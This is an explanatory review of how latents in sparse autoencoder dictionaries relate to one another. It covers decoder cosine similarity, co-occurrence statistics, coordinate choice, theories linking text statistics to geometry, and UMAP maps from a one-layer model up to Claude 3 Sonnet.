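# Structure across a sparse autoencoder's dictionary: neighbourhoods, co-occurrence and composition

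## Dictionaries, latents and ways to compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Most work with SAEs takes latents one at a time. A researcher looks at the text a latent responds to and gives the latent a label, such as "Arabic script" or "DNA sequences". But a dictionary can hold thousands or millions of latents, and many are related to one another. Some add nearly the same thing to the sum, some respond to the same passages, and some are blends of others. Researchers have been mapping these relations since about 2023 and still disagree about where they come from.

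### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into an activation vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents each property of the text as a direction in this space. The properties it represents are called features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduced the assumption to two parts: features combine by addition, and a more intense feature is a longer arrow in the same direction. The activation on a French sentence about cooking would then be roughly a "French" arrow plus a "cooking" arrow, plus arrows for any other features present.

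A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more than n properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a way around this limit, called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n. However, the features interfere with each other, so when one is present, several others appear to be faintly present too. Interference is less of a problem for rare features, because two of them seldom occur together.

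"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

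If a model uses superposition, no single neuron need correspond to a feature, and researchers have to recover the directions some other way. The SAE became the standard tool for this. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote the decomposition as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset and m is the number of latents, also called the dictionary width. Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, a vector of length one. Each fᵢ(x) is how strongly latent i fires on x, and is zero or positive. On any token nearly all these strengths are zero, so the sum has few nonzero terms.

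The strengths come from the encoder. For each latent it takes the activation, weighs its entries, adds a constant and sets any negative result to zero:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

Each latent has an encoder vector wᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two need not match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the encoder weights as a gate and the decoder weights as the content the latent writes, and rejects encoder similarity as a test of whether two latents are redundant. This is why studies of a dictionary's geometry usually compare decoder directions.

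Training adjusts all these quantities together so as to make one number, the loss, small:

loss = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x)) ]

The first term is the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The second, the sparsity term, is the sum of the firing strengths, known as L1, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why the decoder directions must have length one. Without this constraint, training could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, so the penalty would no longer constrain anything.

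Researchers mostly want to minimise L0, the number of latents active on an input. L1 is a substitute that works with gradient-based training, but it also weakens the activations of latents that should fire. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several alternatives. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, a BatchTopK SAE shares a fixed total across a batch of inputs, and a JumpReLU SAE learns thresholds below which latents stay at zero.

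The survey also notes that an SAE with a low loss reconstructs activations well from few latents, but those latents may not match the model's features. Researchers can check for a match on synthetic data, where the true features are known, but nobody knows the true features of a language model. For this reason, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned encoder-decoder pair and "feature" for the property that such a pair may capture.

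A dictionary has no obvious right size. When Bricken and colleagues went from a dictionary of 512 latents to one of 4,096, a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) was replaced by three narrower ones, an effect they named feature splitting.

### What a list of labels leaves out

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that even a perfect label for every latent would not explain the activation space. Suppose someone rebuilt the space from a list of what each latent means and when it fires, choosing directions at random but keeping them nearly perpendicular. The same latents would fire on the same text, but the original placement of the directions would be lost, and Mendel claims that a model could make less use of the copy for that reason. Supplying the decoder matrix would restore the placement, but a large matrix that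 nobody can read doesn't explain the space either.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the labels-only view a "bag of features" and leave open how serious a problem it is. If only the relations between close neighbours matter, the view may need modest additions, but if a model depends on how every feature is positioned relative to every other, methods that extract single directions have a fundamental problem.

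*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents that were active for the noun alone. The latents active for "red car" may therefore not be simply those for "car" plus a few more.

The relations between latents need study in their own right. Two latents can have similar decoder directions. They can also fire together more often than expected by chance, or never fire together. A composed latent is a mixture of others, and its direction is the sum of directions that could be represented separately. In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's direction. In tiling, a group of latents divides one continuous quantity between them.

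### Comparing directions

The usual measure of how alike two directions are is cosine similarity:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖‖dⱼ‖)

For decoder directions of length one, the denominator is 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. In two dimensions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. The latents with the highest cosine to a given latent form its neighbourhood.

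Cosine similarity is easy to compute because it needs only the SAE's weights, but using no text also limits it. A high cosine shows that two latents write in similar directions, but not whether they are ever active on the same tokens (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, 2026).

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that similarity in direction and similarity in firing are independent in principle, even in an SAE that reconstructs its input exactly. If one latent is replaced with two copies that share its direction, one firing on half of the inputs and the other on the rest, the copies have a cosine of 1 but never fire together. Two latents with perpendicular directions can also always fire on the same inputs in the same proportion, so that their firing matches perfectly although their cosine is 0. If latents that fire together also point in similar directions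 in a real dictionary, that is therefore an empirical finding about that dictionary.

Each pair of latents adds a term to the average squared length of the latents' summed contributions to the reconstruction. This term is twice the cosine between their directions times the average product of their strengths. It is zero if either factor is zero, so even two latents with nearly identical directions make this term zero if they never fire together.

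### Counting how often latents fire together

To measure co-occurrence, a researcher usually records each latent as firing or not firing in each piece of text, then counts how often latents fire in the same piece. The result depends on the size of the piece, which may be a single token or a longer stretch. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used blocks of 256 tokens and counted a latent as firing only when its strength exceeded 1. In blocks that long, a latent for opening brackets and a latent for closing brackets would often co-occur, even if they never fired on the same token.

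For two latents A and B, let n₁₁ be the number of pieces on which both fire, n₁₀ the number on which only A fires, n₀₁ the number on which only B fires, and n₀₀ the number on which neither fires. Li and colleagues compared five measures built from these four counts. Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, A fires on 200, B on 100 and both on 80. Then n₁₁ = 80, n₁₀ = 120, n₀₁ = 20 and n₀₀ = 9,780. The table gives each measure for this case and for three others in which A and B fire just as often but share a different number of tokens: all 100 of B's, the 2 expected by chance (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01), and none.

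| Measure | Formula | 80 shared | 100 shared | 2 shared (chance) | 0 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dice | 2n₁₁ / (2n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Overlap | n₁₁ / (smaller of n₁₁ + n₁₀ and n₁₁ + n₀₁) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Simple matching | (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁ + n₀₀) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Phi | (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)] | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.01 |

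Simple matching is nearly useless for comparing latents because it counts tokens where neither fires as agreement, and rare latents fire on very few tokens. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, two rare latents can score 0.99 if they overlap as much as possible and still score 0.97 if they never fire together. Nearly all of either score comes from the 9,700 or more tokens where neither fires.

Jaccard and Dice ignore tokens on which neither latent fires. Jaccard is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Dice counts the shared tokens twice and always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. Overlap divides the number of shared tokens by the number on which the rarer latent fires, which makes it good at detecting a specific latent that fires only where a general one does. It can also easily mislead, because a latent that fires on 90% of all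 tokens will have an overlap of about 0.90 with almost any rare latent, related or not.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. It is zero when the latents fire independently, however common either one is, so it corrects for the problem with overlap. Phi can reach 1 only when both latents fire equally often, which is why perfect nesting scores only 0.70 in the table. For rare latents, it can barely fall below zero. Two rare latents that exclude each other completely get −0.01, which is hard to tell from no relation. A count of zero shared tokens isn't conclusive either, because if 2 were expected, independent latents would still share none about 13% of the time. Showing that two rare latents never fire together therefore takes much more text than showing that they often do.

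All five measures discard firing strengths. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version that keeps them, dividing the average product of the two latents' strengths by the square root of the product of their average squares. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the cosine similarity between the two latents' strengths across the whole text.

### Where structure could come from

Li and colleagues found structure at several scales but noted that they had not explained why it forms. It could come from the model's own organisation, the statistics of the text, or the pressure of SAE training, and more than one of these can contribute to the same pattern.

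The most interesting possibility is that the structure belongs to the model, which places related features near each other because its later layers use that arrangement. Bricken and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. Several features that fire on full stops in different contexts should all raise the probability of a capital letter next, and features with similar effects should have similar directions. They also pointed out that a latent's downstream effects can provide evidence about the model specifically. An SAE trains on activations alone, with no access to how later layers use them, so if those effects make sense, the model must be the reason.

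But text has its own structure, and almost any reasonable representation of text would inherit some of it. Mendel gives the example of a sentence about blue boats, which will sit near sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things in any space that reflects meaning. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed that such structure can arise without a language model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text, ignoring word order, and trained a simple autoencoder to compress the records. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The month columns of the raw data also formed a circle when projected onto their two main axes. Related words clustered clearly at 200 dimensions and less so at 800, but the clustering returned when training penalised large weights.

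Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that features which occur together tend to have perpendicular directions, and lie side by side only when the network runs short of space, while features that exclude each other tend to have opposite directions. The same text statistics can thus produce different geometry, depending on how much room the network has and how it was trained. A control by Bricken and colleagues rules out only the crudest version of the text explanation. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their language model and trained a new SAE on the result. Many of the new SAE's latents fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model had therefore added something to the raw distribution of tokens, though it could still have learned its arrangement of features from co-occurrence.

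Dorrell asks whether an odd pattern in a dictionary reflects the network or "an SAE-imposed distortion", and derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 loss. One condition is that no latent fires only while another is active. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a "dog" latent that fires only when an "animal" latent does, even if the model stores the two in exactly that way, so the absence of such a latent is no evidence about the model. Another condition is that two latents that are never silent at the same time cannot stably have closely aligned directions. The loss may therefore account for some of the link between having similar directions and firing together.

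Dorrell's results describe an ideal dictionary, which working SAEs only approximate. These SAEs meet the conditions on their training data but fail increasingly on more distant data. Changing the type of SAE does not remove the problem. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and that these assumptions determine which concepts it can detect. If a pattern disappears under a different design, the first SAE may have created it, or the second may be unable to represent it.

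## What cosine similarity between two latents shows

### How similar random directions are

Two unrelated directions seldom have a cosine of exactly zero, so a similarity means something only if it exceeds what chance produces. We can calculate the chance level from two random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. Activation vectors in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02.

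A latent's nearest neighbour is the best match out of thousands, so its cosine must be higher than a random pair's would need to be to suggest a real relationship. The largest of n random cosines in d dimensions is about √(2 ln n / d), which gives 0.09 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The formula slightly overestimates at this size, and the typical value is nearer 0.08. The closest of all 134 million pairs in such a dictionary should have a cosine of about 0.12 by chance alone.

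The threshold depends much more on the dimension of the space than on the number of latents. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents raises it only from 0.09 to 0.11, but reducing the dimension from 2,304 to 512 raises it to 0.19. A neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.15 is therefore surprising in 2,304 dimensions but ordinary in 512.

The calculation also assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. If they mostly lay within 200 of the 2,304 dimensions, the threshold would be about 0.31. A fairer baseline would use random directions with the same overall spread as the real ones.

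### What can raise a cosine

A cosine well above the bar needs an explanation, and several different causes can give similar values. In this table, a, b, c and e are perpendicular unit vectors.

| Relation | Example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | a and a | 1 |
| A mixture of two equal parts, and one part | (a + b)/√2 and a | 0.71 |
| A mixture of four equal parts, and one part | (a + b + c + e)/2 and a | 0.50 |
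| Two mixtures that share one of their two parts | (a + b)/√2 and (a + c)/√2 | 0.50 |
| A direction with a smaller share of another added | b + a/2, rescaled, and a | 0.45 |
| A shared offset that makes up half of each squared length | (a + b)/√2 and (a + c)/√2, where every latent contains a | 0.50 |
| Neighbouring months on a circle | 30° apart | 0.87 |
| Months two apart on a circle | 60° apart | 0.50 |

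The second row is the simplest composed latent, and absorption could produce the fifth. A shared offset is a component common to all the directions, perhaps because the activations sit far from the origin. If it makes up a fraction s of each direction's length and is perpendicular to the rest, two directions whose cosine would be r without the offset have a cosine of s² + (1 − s²)r. The cosine of an unrelated pair therefore rises from 0 to s².

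A cosine of 0.50 appears four times in the table, so that value alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Comparing more latents can help. An offset makes even unrelated pairs look alike, and subtracting the average direction largely removes it. A mixture is close to each of its parts, which are perpendicular to each other. On a circle, similarity falls steadily with distance, from 0.87 for neighbouring months to 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart.

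Causes can also combine. If the circle of months sits on an offset as long as its radius, the same cosines become 0.93, 0.50 and 0. No two months have a negative cosine, and the circle shows only in the differences between the cosines.

### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If we double the second entry of every activation vector and halve every weight the next layer applies to that entry, the next layer computes exactly what it did before. But the directions become (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.35. Halving the entry and doubling the weights would instead raise it to 0.83.

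The same trick works with any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo). Multiplying the activations by the matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. In general, cosines stay the same only if the matrix rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the space.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sorted common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear change preserves whether some directions lie in the span of others, but it can alter cosines, angles and nearest neighbours. They also worked out that if an SAE's decoder directions change along with the activations and the encoder compensates, every latent fires on the same tokens as before, with the same strength, although the cosines between decoder directions have changed. Reconstruction error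 can change too, because only rotations and reflections preserve squared distance. An SAE trained afresh in stretched coordinates would therefore count some errors more heavily and could learn a different dictionary.

How much of this freedom a real model has varies between its parts. An attention head compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others. In the ordinary design, a matching change to the keys cancels any invertible change to the queries. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between keys are not a property of the function the model computes.

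That change has no effect on the residual stream, the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer and on which many SAEs are trained. Most current models also divide each residual-stream activation by its size before passing it to a layer. Stretching one axis changes that size by a different factor for each token, which no fixed set of weights can undo. Cosines in the residual stream are therefore much better defined than cosines between keys, though they are not necessarily meaningful.

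Training can fix the scale of each coordinate or leave it arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item. Under one common training penalty, stretching an axis of the item vectors and shrinking the same axis of the user vectors can change the cosines between items without changing any prediction. In an extreme case, one such stretch makes the cosine between every two different items zero. A second penalty, which acts on the two sets of vectors separately, as weight decay does in deep networks, gives unique cosines. Steck and colleagues say it remains an open question whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

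### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a principle that would pick out meaningful coordinates. They worked at the very end of a language model, where the probability of each possible next token y after a text x depends on the dot product of a vector for the text and a vector for the token:

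P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Every probability stays the same when a change to the text vectors λ cancels an invertible change to all the token vectors γ. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not single out one notion of angle.

They hold that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. Language and gender can vary independently, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian cannot, because both change the language. A causal inner product is any replacement for the dot product that makes every pair of concepts that can vary independently perpendicular.

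To find one, Park and colleagues assumed that if someone draws a random word from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept reveals little about its value on another. From this they derived

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The formula amounts to shrinking the axes along which token vectors vary a lot, stretching those along which they vary little, and then taking the ordinary dot product. This rescaling is called whitening. The derivation allows a family of formulas, and the simplest was chosen without a principle for preferring it.

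They tested the formula on 27 concepts in Meta's Llama 2 7B, estimating each concept from word pairs such as "actor" and "actress". Most concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well on Llama 2, but it failed on Gemma 2B, where the causal version still gave the expected pattern.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost all vectors perpendicular. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than its vectors had dimensions, whitening would make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the tokens meant. Real vocabularies are larger, but in a high-dimensional space the result is nearly the same. In their tests, words for joy centred on zero along the "sadness" direction, although opposites should fall on its negative side.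 Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same patterns as real ones, and so did a random, untrained matrix of token vectors.

The concepts that were not perpendicular might be better evidence. Park and colleagues found clear similarities among verb forms and among pairs of languages, but shared words could explain some of these. If a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of equal length, b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5. The step from "accept" to "accepts" would then resemble the step from "accept" to "accepted" even if all three vectors were random. The language results also fit this explanation, because English-to-French resembled French-to-German but was nearly perpendicular to German-to-Spanish, with which it shares no language.

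The proposal also covers only the final layer, while most SAEs train on intermediate activations. Researchers who study SAE dictionaries have mostly kept using ordinary cosine similarity.

### Mendel's argument and the replies

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argued that cosine similarities between latents should be meaningless if superposition fully explained an activation space. On that account, two features would have a nonzero cosine only because there are more features than dimensions. Any arrangement with low interference would work, so chance would determine which features ended up close together, and a latent's nearest neighbours would have nothing to do with its meaning.

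Real dictionaries have structure that a shortage of dimensions cannot explain. Mendel points out, for example, that the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. Two-dimensional maps of decoder directions also show extensive structure, whereas leftover noise should look like a random scatter. Feature splitting likewise suggests that a latent's direction is closely tied to its meaning.

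Mendel also expects many undiscovered shapes. Circles are flat and easy to plot, and researchers already knew them from networks that do clock arithmetic, so circles may be the shape they were best prepared to notice. In the comments under the post, one of the researchers who found the circles was less sure, because the team had looked at about 2,000 groups of similar latents from Mistral 7B and only the days and months were clearly interesting. The researcher added that the method might have missed other shapes.

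An SAE trained on a model's token embeddings could reconstruct them perfectly by giving each token its own latent, if it had more latents than the vocabulary has tokens. But this would not explain why the embeddings are where they are.

Mendel's post conceded that a more sophisticated account might specify the correlations between features and treat the rest of their placement as random. In the most important reply, commenters argued that a full set of pairwise similarities leaves almost nothing else to be random. If the columns of a matrix D are the unit-length decoder directions, then DᵀD is the table of all their cosines. Any two matrices of the same size with the same table differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the table already determines every circle and cluster.

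This makes the concession larger than it looks but does not make the space easier to understand. For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the table has 134 million separate cosines, while D has only 38 million entries.

The reply is exact if "correlations" means cosines. If it means how often features occur together, the reply holds only if co-occurrence determines direction, and the constructions by Suvorikova and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. An explanation in terms of the text therefore also needs a theory of how training turns co-occurrence into direction.

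### Deriving directions from co-occurrence

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, developed such a theory for word embeddings. These are older and simpler models, such as word2vec, that learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. To a good approximation, their vectors have dot products that match a table M:

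Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other. If the two words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ and the entry would be 0. The entry is 0.67 for words that co-occur twice as often as expected by chance and −2 for words that never co-occur. With few dimensions, the vectors capture only the strongest patterns in the table.

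Karkada and colleagues then assumed that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, which is close to true on Wikipedia. From this they proved that each main component of the month vectors is a sine or cosine wave over the year. The two largest components complete one cycle a year and together form a circle. Smaller ones complete two cycles, three cycles and so on, which adds ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory places them on an open curve.

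Word vectors trained on Wikipedia had both shapes. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. Activations in Gemma 2 2B also had both shapes, and those for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because the model splits numbers into separate digits.

The team also tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together. They set every month–month entry in the table to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from their co-occurrence with other words, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". A table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but a table with number words instead of the seasonal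 ones was not.

Two latents can therefore have similar directions because they fire alongside the same other latents, even if they rarely fire together. If their cosine is high but their phi coefficient is near zero, the similarity could still come from the statistics of the text.

Prieto and colleagues explain why a nonlinear network would place related features together when it could try to keep them all apart. In their autoencoder for word lists, the output for word i, before a final step that sets negative values to zero, is

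‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

Each f is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, each w is a word's direction, which need not have length one, and bᵢ is a constant. The sum in the middle is the interference from other words, which is noise when the words are unrelated but can help when they are related. For example, "December" raises the output for "Christmas", which often appears in the same text. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

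Sharing directions also reduces the total squared weight, from roughly the number of words when each is stored separately to m when all are projected onto m shared dimensions. This explains why the clusters returned when training penalised large weights.

Words that the network stored badly, for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance, still landed among related words. A sensible neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the concept precisely.

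Correlations in the data also make the arrangement more repeatable. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained ten small models in each of several settings and checked whether the same pairs of classes had high cosines in different models. The correlation between two models' cosines was about 0.17 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 with inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 with global correlations. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers need this kind of agreement between training runs before they can treat a geometric pattern as more than a fact about one set of weights.

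A task can create geometry without any co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map. A linear readout recovered the positions of cities it had not been fitted to, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only the directions that encoded position lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%.

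One proposed test for whether a pattern comes from the data or the task is to compare it with how often the features appear together. If the two match, the pattern probably comes from the data, and if the features are uncorrelated, it probably comes from the task. This test is hard to apply to months in a language model because months have circular co-occurrence in text, but a model that answers questions about dates could also use a circle to do the arithmetic.

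Neither theory includes an SAE. Karkada and colleagues' proofs are about word vectors, and Prieto and colleagues chose the features in advance. An SAE's decoder directions could differ from the directions of the model's features. If two features were perpendicular and an SAE learned a latent for each and a third for their equal mixture, the third would have a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others. Nothing in the model's own geometry would correspond to that similarity.

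## Maps of neighbouring latents, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

A table of cosines is hard to read for more than a few latents, so researchers often plot a dictionary's decoder directions on a flat map. Each point is one latent, and latents with similar directions should land near each other. Bricken and colleagues published such maps for a one-layer language model in 2023, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Both teams used a general-purpose program called UMAP.

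### How UMAP draws a map

UMAP builds a network of links between nearby points and then lays the network out on a page. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe both stages. The program first finds the k nearest neighbours of each point. For decoder directions, the distance is usually 1 minus the cosine. Each neighbour at distance d then gets a link of strength

w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

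Here ρ is the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σ separately for each point so that the strengths of the point's k links add up to log₂ k.

Suppose k is 4, so the strengths must add up to 2. Latent A has four close neighbours, while latent B has only the faint similarities we would expect between random directions.

| Neighbour | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
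| Cosine with A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Cosine with B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Link strength, for A and for B | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A and B get the same links. Subtracting ρ gives the nearest neighbour full strength however far away it is, and dividing by σ magnifies B's tiny differences in distance until they match A's. The link from one point to another can differ in strength from the link back, so UMAP merges the two strengths, p and q, into a single link of strength p + q − pq.

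UMAP lays out the network by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen points apart, in smaller and smaller steps. The user sets k and the minimum distance between points on the page. McInnes and colleagues consider this distance a mostly aesthetic choice, but k can change what the map seems to show. When they scattered points at random through a cube, a small k produced structure that was not in the data.

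### Distances and gaps on the page

Latents that form a tight island on the map are not necessarily close together in the original space, because UMAP scales distances separately around each point when it links neighbours.

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) studied the problem in t-SNE, an older program that also draws maps from nearest neighbours. They proved that any map with well-separated clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged. UMAP lacks this exact property, but in their tests it still drew distinct clusters after they had nearly erased the separation in the data.

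They also took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. When the changes were carefully chosen, both programs produced strikingly different pictures. The unrelated latents in an SAE's dictionary are close to this kind of data, on which the programs are least stable. The squared distance between two decoder directions of length one is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 2 and typically varies by only 2%.

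Exaggeration can be useful, however, because noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a program that ignores this constant can recover groups that the noise obscures. An island on the map can therefore be a real but weakly separated group, and the map doesn't show how weak the separation is.

The gaps between islands are even less reliable. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in UMAP and t-SNE maps need not reflect the original space. In *ActUp*'s (2023) experiments, changing the layout's starting positions moved the clusters relative to one another. The maps can also hide outliers. In a sample of 5,050 users from financial data, Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE mixed 50 fraudulent users in with the rest, although a simple linear projection separated most of them. A latent drawn inside an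 island may not belong there, so its cosine similarities with the other members need checking.

### Splitting in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model and plotted three dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, on one map. The dictionaries can share a map because all their decoder directions lie in the same 512-dimensional space. Latents for base64, Arabic script and many other specific contexts formed isolated clusters.

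Some clumping on a combined map is inevitable. If all three SAEs learn the same latent, its three copies have nearly identical directions and land in the same place, even if nothing else in the dictionaries resembles them. But the base64 island contains more than copies of one latent, since the middle dictionary has three different base64 latents and the widest has many more.

Together, those three latents cover what a single base64 latent covers in the smallest dictionary. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. This makes sense because the model's tokenizer would usually have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third latent responds to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, though this pattern wasn't obvious at first. One of the tokens it particularly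 responds to, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces.

The team traced how latents split from one dictionary to the next by comparing firing strengths instead of positions on the map. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of strengths twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fires and once on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the higher value. They linked the pair if that value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the diagram readable.

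The smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which predicts words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The widest has more specific versions, including one for machine learning that predicts "dataset" and "classifier" and one for abstract algebra that predicts "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents merged as well as split as the dictionaries got wider, so the links between them did not form a tree.

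Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a fixed set of true features packed into tight groups. A narrow dictionary would cover each group with one broad latent, and a wider one would use several specific latents. This would explain both the islands and the splitting, and make the choice of dictionary width less critical.

They also considered that the SAE itself might create such latents. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" separately. One latent for "the in physics" can then replace two active latents, so the L1 penalty favours it even though the model has no such feature. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They still expected some of these to match real features of the model, because a model that only added "words that follow 'the'" to "words common in physics" would make less sharp predictions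 than one that represented the combination directly.

### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that people were using in practice. They used cosine similarity to explore the neighbourhoods of a few latents.

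*Scaling Monosemanticity* found that the latents near one for the Golden Gate Bridge represented other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Farther away were latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County, and farther still were latents for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye and the Médoc wine region. The paper concluded that the distance between decoder directions roughly tracks how related the concepts are.

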